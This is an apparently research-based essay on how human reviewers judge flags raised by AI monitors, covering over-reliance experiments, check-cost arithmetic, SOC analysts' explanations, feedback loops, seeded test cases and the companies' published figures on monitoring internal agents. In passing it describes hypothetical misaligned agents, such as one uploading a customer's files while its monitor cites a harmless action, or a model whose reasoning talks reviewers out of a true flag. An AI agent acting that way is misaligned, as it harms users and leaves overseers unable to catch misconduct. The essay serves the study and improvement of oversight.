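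A language model can write an innocent reading of almost any request, including the ones that deserve a ban, so the existence of one doesn't show that the request is innocent. The reading is useful when it cites details the reviewer can look up, such as the accident in message 1, and when it identifies any part of the conversation that doesn't fit. For the account selling stolen mailboxes, an accurate version would have to state that no innocent reading explains the sales. The next section covers experiments on how far persuasive reasons of either kind sway reviewers.

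The longer version also takes more time to read, perhaps half a minute. That is worthwhile for an agent's run with thousands of actions. But the teacher's whole conversation is about as short as the justification, so the company could instead show the reviewer the conversation with the policy clause beside it.

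## When reasons improve judgement and when they only produce agreement

A reviewer who reads that the chemistry teacher was using "an educational pretext" can accept the accusation or check it against the conversation. The choice depends on how sure the reviewer already is, how bad a mistake would be and how long the check takes. A written reason can change all three, and it can discourage a check as easily as prompt one.

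### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the reviewer's belief that the monitor is right, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong flag, *r* the chance that checking exposes the error, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *L* × *r* > *c*

This is a simple version of an account in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. The account comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The table sets *L* at 100 and *r* at 0.9.

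| What comes with the flag | *p* | *c* | Expected saving from a check | Does the reviewer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.80 | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| Fluent reason | 0.95 | 10 | 4.5 | No |
| Fluent reason with a quotation | 0.95 | 2 | 4.5 | Yes |

The reviewer in the middle row is behaving sensibly if the monitor really is right 95% of the time. But *p* is only the reviewer's belief, and a language model can write an equally fluent reason for a wrong flag. If the monitor is still right only 80% of the time, the average loss per flag is 20 when the reviewer accepts flags unchecked, compared with 12 when the reviewer checks each one (10 for the check and 2 for the errors it misses).

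A quotation can also backfire by lowering *r*. If reading only the quoted line exposes 3 errors in 10, the saving in the last row falls to 1.5, too little to justify the check. The reviewer may then feel the case is settled after checking the one line the monitor chose. A quotation has to make the whole judgement easier to check, which is why message numbers and surrounding lines matter.

The values in the formula are also the reviewer's own, which may differ from the company's. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that security staff overrode AI advice partly based on what they could defend under scrutiny. If nobody ever questions a reviewer about wrongful bans, the reviewer has little reason to check for them.

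### Experiments on over-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a monitor's judgement when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how explanations affect both. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

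People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right, better than the AI alone or unaided people (82%). People who saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted got 88% right. Explanations brought no significant gain on this task or the others. For beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

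Even when an expert chose the highlights for the beer reviews, participants who saw them were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, although more of them called its help useful (70% compared with 57%). Explanations did seem to help with book reviews when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that such explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies with 731 people, they used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked the right one 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50-by-50 grids where following a line was much easier than searching for a way out, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

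The same route written in words ("left, up, right") was no better than the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, and one version coloured everything beyond that wall blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance, as the formula predicts for a larger *L*.

Explanations made errors easier to catch in the mazes than they would in a review queue, because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke a rule. A monitor can quote a conversation accurately and still misjudge it, so checking the quote may not reveal the error.

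Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made the answer verifiable and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five results where people could verify the answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, which include the SHAP trials with students and fraud analysts, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough for this without an explanation.

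Fok and Weld did this sorting after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, it fits the maze studies, and it suggests dividing a flag into parts. Reviewers can easily use a quotation to check whether message 14 asks for a password. Judging whether the user means harm is closer to the beer reviews, where highlighted words show what influenced the AI but don't settle the answer. If a reason quotes the password request and then asserts bad intent, the quotation may make the assertion seem more credible.

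### When people and AI work together

A reviewer with a monitor's advice may do better than a reviewer alone and still do worse than the monitor. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

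Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

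Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the gains were also larger when the AI was the stronger partner. If an explanation only makes people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are, their scores will rise even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory and don't claim that explanations caused the gains.

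Results on both measures were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A review team could divide a case in a similar way, with the monitor finding the relevant passages and the reviewer judging them in light of the account's history.

### What studies of language models have added

Most of the older experiments used highlights or charts as explanations. Experiments since 2025 with arguments written by language models have mostly found the same rise in agreement. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

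Showing an AI's reasoning can make people agree with it more, even when they know something important that the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this by telling participants that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, personality fit. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. A reviewer who knows about a client's security contract is in a similar position. The monitor's account of the attack code could be entirely correct and still draw the reviewer's attention away from the contract that makes the code legitimate.

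The most useful result for designing flags comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

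Sending those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping the people. Showing them the AI's label, confidence and explanation made them rely on the AI too much. Showing them only the search results and selected quotations avoided this and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that people got about 85% of the hard sentences right.

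This arrangement resembles a cascade that sends uncertain flags to reviewers. The monitor's conclusion is most likely to be wrong in those cases, so a persuasive conclusion does the most damage there. The monitor's search for evidence can still be valuable. But as people became more practised, the quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered people more strongly made them less accurate. A company can't assume that the results of testing a display on new reviewers will hold a year later.

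Evidence also doesn't guarantee that people notice a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined people overseeing coding agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, such as faulty refund logic. Some participants failed to catch the defect even after evidence of it appeared. Participants had to notice the mismatch, get the code corrected and verify the new version, and oversight could fail at any step. Oversight improved in a second round, so practice may help with this kind of checking even if practice makes assistance less useful.

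### Reported trust and measured accuracy

Companies often ask staff whether they trust a tool, because this is much easier than measuring whether the tool made their verdicts more accurate. But staff can trust a tool that doesn't improve their accuracy, or distrust one that does.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that stated a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked a language model's claims to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

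People also seem to judge an explanation by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their trust mainly followed whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and many who missed an error reported high trust. An AI company that asks its reviewers to rate the quality of a monitor's written reasons may therefore be measuring how often the reviewers agree with the monitor.

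In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with security knowledge decided which internet domains to block with help from an AI. Those who saw explanations reported less trust in the AI and performed no better, though they didn't find the work more demanding. The participants seem to have applied their own criteria, and seeing the AI's cutoff for blocking a domain may have made them doubt it.

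*Too Much to Trust?*, a survey and interview study by Rastogi and colleagues, plots trust rising as explanations get more detailed, then falling when they become too detailed. The researchers based the curve on interview statements they coded for trust and complexity, so its peak is the amount of detail that analysts said they trusted most. Nobody knows whether that amount also leads to the best verdicts. One analyst was content with extra information that was 60% accurate because staff would learn from experience when it was wrong, but they can learn that only if somebody tells them about their mistakes.

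In the paper's simulated SOC, explanations adapted to the analyst's role also cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert. The paper doesn't give the number of analysts or the share of verdicts that were correct. "Trust accuracy" rose from 64% to 82%, but it measures how often analysts' trust matched the model's confidence, so an analyst who fully trusts a confident but mistaken model would score well.

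### When to show the reason

If an early reason raises *p* too much, a company can delay it, make it optional or pair it with a counterargument. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. Some of the 199 participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds.

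| When the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Advice on request, after a first choice or after a wait | 27% | 48% |

The delays helped, but people without AI still did far better on these questions. Overall accuracy was about the same with the delays (57%) as without them (56%), which implies that people did about 5 percentage points worse with the delays when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of delay, so the experiment can't show which one a company should choose. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

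Showing the reason only on request takes the least time, since a reviewer who can decide from the evidence never has to read it. It also does not affect *p* until the reviewer wants help. But a hurried reviewer may ask for the reason instead of reading the conversation. Jain and colleagues' results suggest showing quotations by default and keeping the monitor's conclusion behind a button.

Reviewers who reach a first verdict before seeing the monitor's reason have an independent view to compare it with. This works best when they can reach a sensible verdict quickly, as with the teacher's two messages. For an agent's run with thousands of actions, a first verdict without help would take hours or be a guess. The monitor could instead start by showing the reviewer where to look, and hold back its interpretation. Reviewers may also stick to their first verdict out of pride or inertia, even when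 the monitor gives a good reason to change it.

Presenting arguments for both sides is meant to stop people from deciding on the strength of one fluent argument. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this approach in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using science and maths problems that participants knew too little to solve. Participants in five groups of 25 judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers given below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

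| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for both sides. But the fall from 53% to 47% is only about six answers out of 100, which could easily be chance, and full reasoning led to just as many correct judgements. Bansal and colleagues also tested explaining two possible answers and found no significant gain over explaining one. The two-sided format is promising for cases a reviewer can't check directly, but there is little evidence for it.

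A visible error history would show the reviewer how often similar flags had proved right, which should keep *p* near its true value however well the reason is written. The closest test is by Bansal and colleagues, who told participants after every question whether they had been right. Explanations still made people accept wrong answers on two of the three tasks. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because the scores couldn't show which answers were wrong among those with the same confidence. An error history also couldn't show which flags were wrong among similar ones.

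None of these studies reports how long each design would take a person reviewing an AI monitor's flags. The next table gives rough estimates, assuming a reading speed of 240 words per minute, 60-word arguments and 100 flags a day.

| Design | Extra time per flag | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reason on request, opened for half the flags | Saves about 6 seconds | Saves about 10 minutes |
| Reason after a recorded first verdict | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
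| Arguments for both sides instead of one | 15 seconds | 25 minutes |
| One line of error history | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Forced wait of 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |

Reviewing 100 flags at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, so most of these measures add little time by comparison. The forced wait is hard to justify because recording a first verdict takes a third as long and also gives the company a verdict it can use.

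### When a weak reason sinks a true flag

Research on explanations has mostly worried about over-reliance, but where most flags are false, a reviewer's natural default is to dismiss. The earlier rule for when a flag is worth checking then applies, with *M* as the loss from missing a true flag and *r* added as the chance that a check reveals it:

*p* × *M* × *r* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 0.08, *M* is 200, *r* is 0.9 and *c* is 10. A check saves 14.4 on average, which is more than *c*, so the reviewer opens the case. If a clumsy reason halves *p* to 0.04, the saving falls to 7.2, which is less than *c*, and the reviewer dismisses the flag without opening the case. Cutting *c* to 2 makes the check worthwhile again here too, so easily checked evidence protects against both mistakes, whereas persuasive writing only replaces one with the other.

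Showing that a monitor's reason is wrong doesn't show that the run was safe. For example, a monitor might correctly flag a run in which an agent uploaded a customer's files at action 900, but cite action 40, where the agent deleted a temporary folder. The reviewer looks at action 40, sees that it was harmless and closes the case. Fok and Weld point out a similar asymmetry in mazes, where finding that a proposed route goes through a wall shows that the route is wrong but not that the maze has no exit.

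A weak reason is still evidence that a flag is false. If the monitor gives weak reasons for 20% of true flags and 60% of false ones, a weak reason cuts the odds that a flag is true by two thirds, so an 8.3% chance falls to 2.9%. That may be low enough to dismiss suspected spam, but not a suspected attempt to make a nerve agent. In serious cases, the reviewer could ask the monitor for other passages before closing the flag, which takes far less time than reading the whole run.

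Some remedies for over-reliance could make this problem worse. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were more cautious about wrong answers when they saw contradictions, but a true flag can also come with a muddled reason. Arguments for both sides give the reviewer a case for dismissing the flag, and a misbehaving model's written reasoning may do the same. An error history such as "2 of the last 100 flags confirmed" is accurate and useful, but it could strengthen the cry-wolf effect unless the severity of the harm appears beside it.

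### From balanced tests to a queue of rare cases

The experiments that measured over-reliance mostly used an AI that was right 50% to 84% of the time. In the earlier example, only 900 of the 50,000 flags (1.8%) are true. At that rate, if reasons make reviewers agree more often without helping them tell true flags from false ones, most of the additional flags they accept will be false.

Suppose a fluent reason raises the share of flags that reviewers confirm by 4 percentage points, for true and false flags alike, which is about the increase in the personality-fit experiment. Accuracy would not change in a test with equal numbers of true and false flags, but in the queue reviewers would confirm 36 more true flags and 1,964 more false ones. If each confirmation leads to a ban, these additional confirmations would ban about 55 innocent users for every harmful one.

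By the same arithmetic, forced thinking looks better for these flags than it did in the meal experiment. Participants' accuracy there rose 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell about 5 when it was right, so forced thinking improves overall accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time, and it is wrong on 98% of these flags. But losing 5 points on the true flags would mean missing 45 more of the 900, and for weapons requests that could outweigh many avoided false accusations.

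These sums show only how much the mix of cases matters, because the experimental rates probably won't carry over to real monitoring. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty flags in a row is unlikely to follow the next one as readily as a volunteer follows an AI that is usually right. In such a queue, reviewers may over-rely on the monitor's flags less often than the experiments suggest, and under-rely on them more often. Over-reliance is a greater danger for flags that have already passed several filters, because precision is higher there and reviewers have learned to expect true cases.

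Reviewers also know the policies and have more at stake than volunteers working for a bonus of a few cents, which should make them check more. But they work for months and seldom find out whether they were right, which may make them check less. Bansal and colleagues' participants worked for about 15 minutes and learned after each question whether they had been right.

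## Recording, checking and learning from reviewers' verdicts

When a reviewer closes a flag, the company can record the verdict, the reviewer's reason for it, or both. Engineers may use these records to set thresholds and retrain monitors, senior staff may use them to decide what happens to an account, and a user or a police officer may later ask what the verdict was based on. Since reviewers seldom find out whether they were right, a mistaken verdict can stay in the records unless somebody looks for it.

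### Twelve analysts and six real alarms

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether analysts can give the right reason for a verdict. They searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study that had asked working SOC staff to both triage alarms and justify their decisions. That study had four participants, who chose justifications from ready-made answers.

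In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC's past alarms. The analysts had their usual tools, including a database of the organisation's machines, and 30 minutes for all six cases. They decided whether each alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. Three researchers graded the explanations. An explanation generally passed if it showed that the analyst understood the cause, or if another analyst could have used it. Explanations that only said "This is suspicious" or copied the alarm's name did not pass.

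| Case | Alarm | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). They explained 57 of those 60, and 22 of the explanations (39%) identified the real cause. The paper gives 22 as the total, but the counts by case add up to 23. On the two true alarms, the analysts gave the correct verdict in 19 of 24 decisions, so they were not simply dismissing every alarm, which would have been right 67% of the time.

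The gap was widest for the developers' traffic, which was harmless because a firewall rule expressly allowed it. Only one analyst gave that reason, writing "developer test". Another got the verdict right but wrote that somebody was downloading Ubuntu, an operating system. Analysts at this SOC are supposed to investigate such downloads further, so that reason supported the opposite verdict.

Neither experience nor confidence seemed to predict good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good ones. The strongest participants compared several fields in the logs and looked up the machines in the database. One of the weakest participants was highly confident, finished in 18 minutes and wrote that one alarm was OK because the action had been prevented. Many participants complained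 of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how tools organise and present data.

The study is too small to give reliable rates for other teams, and Moosmann and colleagues don't claim otherwise. It covers one SOC and six hand-picked cases. No participant had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the study is a weak test of whether expertise helps. Most participants said they had too little time, and they couldn't consult colleagues, which 92% of participants normally do when unsure. Some may have known the right reason but phrased it badly.

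The grading also involved judgement. The three researchers initially agreed on 82% of the grades, and one of them rejected "developer test" as too vague. The correct verdict for the Windows check is also uncertain. The researchers list it as a false alarm, but in a footnote they describe it as a true alarm, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts gave 54 correct verdicts, or 75%.

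### A good verdict with a bad reason

If a company used these records to teach a language-model monitor to write reasons, 35 of its 57 examples would contain a wrong or vague reason, even if it kept only records with correct verdicts. The verdicts would be much better training data. A company should store verdicts and reasons separately, and keep the reasons out of training until somebody has checked them.

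A bad reason is grounds for doubting the verdict. An analyst who thinks "the action was prevented, so it is OK" will be right about the blocked Wi-Fi transmissions and wrong about the blocked contact with an attacker's server. This analyst's record will look good while most blocked actions are harmless, but the same reasoning will produce many more mistakes if attacks become more common. Checking a sample of reasons can reveal the problem before the verdicts get worse.

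The 39% figure may not carry over to AI monitors. Explaining why a conversation about bleach is harmless is probably easier than interpreting the 31,518 network events in the Windows case. Agent transcripts are more like network logs, since the relevant facts may be thousands of actions apart.

Reviewers could also record their reasons in a form that is easier to check. For the mail-server request, they could link to the verified testing contract instead of writing "legitimate user", which doesn't help the next reviewer. Software can log which messages and records a reviewer opened, with no extra writing by the reviewer. The log shows when a reviewer dismissed a flag without opening the conversation, but not which messages or records convinced the reviewer.

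### How a monitor learns its reviewers' mistakes

In the earlier example of 50,000 flags, reviewers confirmed 1,792 conversations as harmful, but 982 of them (55%) were harmless. A monitor trained on these labels would learn what harm looks like mostly from harmless conversations.

Systematic mistakes in reviewers' verdicts don't cancel out in a large dataset the way random ones partly do. If reviewers tend to confirm anything that mentions toxic gas, a monitor retrained on their verdicts will give chemistry teachers higher scores. Reviewers will then see more flags on chemistry teachers and confirm those too. The monitor's measured precision will hold steady or even rise, because the company measures it with the same reviewers' verdicts.

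Wrong dismissals can cause a monitor to miss a whole type of harm. Suppose 1,000 flags a month concern a new kind of fraud, and 100 are true. Reviewers don't yet know the fraud well, so they confirm only 40 of the true flags and none of the false ones. The recorded precision is then 4% instead of 10%. If the company switches off any category below 5%, it loses 100 true flags a month, and its reviewers lose the chance to learn what the fraud looks like. Few teams go back to dismissed flags, so nobody may notice. Such mistakes can also damage the models themselves, as when faulty training environments stayed in use at Anthropic after reviewers dismissed the warnings.

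Reviewers give no verdict on conversations that the monitor didn't flag. A monitor that found 900 harmful conversations would have the same records whether it missed 100 others or 10,000. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If only patients who test positive get the follow-up examination, doctors can't tell how many sick patients the test missed.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues modelled such a loop in software that sends police to areas where they have already found crime. Because officers find crime where they patrol, the software can keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. AI companies don't seem to have published measurements of this effect in their own monitors, so its size there is unknown. It could arise wherever a company retrains a monitor only on verdicts about that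 monitor's own flags.

### Second reviews and random re-checks

In double review, two people judge the same flag without seeing each other's verdict. If each misses 10% of true flags and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. But some flags are hard for everyone. If 5% of true flags are ones any reviewer would miss, both reviewers will still miss slightly more than 5%.

The company also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. If it acts whenever either reviewer confirms a flag, it will catch more harm but nearly double the number of innocent users it acts against. Sending disagreements to a third, more senior reviewer avoids this. The company can also use disagreements to find where the policy is unclear.

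A high rate of agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. Two reviewers who each confirm 2% of flags at random will agree 96% of the time, since both usually dismiss. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two reviewers agree on 98% of flags, kappa is (0.98 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96), or about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the reviewers are right, because they may share a misconception.

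Reviewing every flag twice doubles the work, so a company might do this only for the most serious categories and re-check a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example, reviewers dismissed 48,208 flags, and about 1 in 536 of those (90 in total) were true. A random sample of 300 dismissed flags would contain no true ones 57% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would have to re-check about 1,600 flags, which takes more than 130 hours at five minutes each.

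The company can find more mistakes in the same time by re-checking high-scoring flags more often. It might re-check 1 in 10 of the dismissed flags with the highest scores and 1 in 200 of the others. To estimate the total number of wrong dismissals, it would then count each mistake in the high-scoring group 10 times and each of the others 200 times. The person re-checking shouldn't know the original verdict, so the sample should include some confirmed flags as well as dismissed ones.

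Unflagged conversations are harder to check. In the same example, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 100 harmful conversations that the monitor missed. Companies will usually find more of them by running a different monitor on part of the unflagged traffic and having people read what it flags, although both monitors may miss the same conversations.

Anthropic's searches for unauthorised access show how much the discovery of incidents can depend on chance if nobody schedules regular checks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company noticed the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the runs that this review had missed, including the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts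 to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Test cases planted in the queue

A company can measure its reviewers' accuracy directly by planting cases whose correct verdict it knows. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. For AI monitors, a planted case might be an invented conversation or a past one that several experts have investigated.

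Suppose reviewers escalate 170 of 200 seeded harmful cases. The estimated rate is *p* = 170/200, or 85%, and the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.85 ± 0.05

The true rate for cases like these is therefore plausibly between 80% and 90%. The company would need 800 cases to halve the width of that interval. Results for individuals are much less certain. If ten reviewers handle 20 seeded cases each and one of them escalates 17, that person's true rate could be from about 64% to 95%, so it would be unfair to rank staff on such figures.

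The interval covers only sampling error. The bigger worry is that seeded cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, because the harm is more obvious or because invented conversations have a recognisable style. Seeding also raises the share of true flags in the queue. If the company adds 200 harmful cases to 10,000 flags of which 180 are true, the share rises from 1.8% to 3.7%. Reviewers who come to expect more true flags may pay closer attention, which is good for safety, but the test then overstates how well they would do without seeding. Spreading the cases over several months reduces this effect.

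Harmful cases alone can't reveal over-reliance, because a reviewer who escalates everything will catch all 200. The company also needs harmless cases that look alarming, such as the chemistry teacher's question, preferably with a fluent but wrong reason from the monitor. Seeded cases are also well suited to comparing verdicts with and without the monitor's reason, because the company knows the correct verdicts.

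Seeded cases can also test reviewers' explanations, because the company knows the real cause. Moosmann and colleagues recommend that SOCs regularly run exercises like theirs, and some of their participants said they had learned from taking part. Telling reviewers the right answer afterwards gives them feedback they rarely get from real flags. The software must record which cases are seeded, so that nobody reports an invented user to the police and the cases don't affect thresholds.

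### What companies publish about human review

Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitors that oversee their internal agents with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. The system catches an attack only if the monitor flags it, later filters keep it, and a reviewer escalates it. If these stages pass on 90%, 60% and 85% of the attacks that reach them, the whole system catches 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.85, or 46%. A company that published only the 90% figure would make its monitoring look almost twice as effective as it is.

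The figures available in early 2026 did not let anyone outside Anthropic and OpenAI work out what share of serious misbehaviour the companies' monitoring would catch. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks got through the later filters to a person. Those filters can drop flags for real problems, as happened with the deleted cluster jobs. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees mostly notice obvious misbehaviour.

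To assess how well monitoring works, outsiders would need to know what share of each kind of traffic is monitored, what share of synthetic attacks reaches a reviewer, what share of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. These figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on internal monitoring that describes how the automated offline monitors work and how the company evaluates them. Outside scrutiny of the report has been limited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an external audit of these reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web.

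METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's report about misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. From the internal report alone, METR could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but it could not re-read dismissed flags to check whether the company's staff had judged them correctly.

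Outside assessors who work inside a company could check its reviewers' verdicts. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, with a secure environment on site. If the assessors can draw their own random sample of dismissed flags, they can estimate reviewers' error rate without relying on the company's choice of examples.

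### What colleagues and the police need

A senior reviewer who takes over an escalated flag needs to know what the first reviewer checked, what they found and what they couldn't settle. A record such as "no contract on file, account history not opened" prevents repeated work and shows where to continue. The first reviewer's opinion is less useful and could influence the senior reviewer.

The police need more, because they may search a home or arrest somebody based on the record. In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. Without the outcomes, nobody can calculate the precision of the referrals.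 OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those details.

One of the cases OpenAI cited shows what can go wrong when a record is incomplete. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

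If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators had only half of the conversation. A message about killing someone can mean something different after a reply that offers to continue a crime story than after one that urges the user to get help. The replies could also strengthen the case against a user, for example if he kept asking for practical details after several warnings. A referral should therefore include both sides of the relevant exchanges, with dates, and keep quotations separate from the company's interpretation.

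Decisions not to refer a case also need a recorded reason. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it did not find a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Staff had read the evidence and disagreed about what to do next, which a better explanation of the monitor's score would not have settled.

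That decision is hard to judge fairly in hindsight, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. But a good record would make it possible to learn from the case. OpenAI later told Canadian officials that it would refer such an account under its revised criteria. According to Rijo, the criteria OpenAI described in April 2026 do not require a user to state a target, means and timing. If reviewers had recorded "no stated target" as their reason for not referring earlier accounts, the company could find those accounts and review them under the new criteria. It would also know not to train a monitor on those decisions as evidence that the accounts were harmless.

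### What the law gives users and regulators

A banned user who wants to appeal needs to know which rule the company applied and which conduct it relied on. An innocent security tester can't respond usefully to a notice that reads only "Our systems detected a violation". If the notice mentioned the mail-server script, the tester could send the client's contract to show that the work was authorized. Companies may have good reasons to withhold some details, such as how the monitor works, but an innocent user rarely needs them.

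In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when the service restricts content or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must include the facts relied on, the rule and why the content breaks it, any use of automated tools to detect the content or make the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision. The article does not require the statement to include the monitor's score or explain how the monitor reached it.

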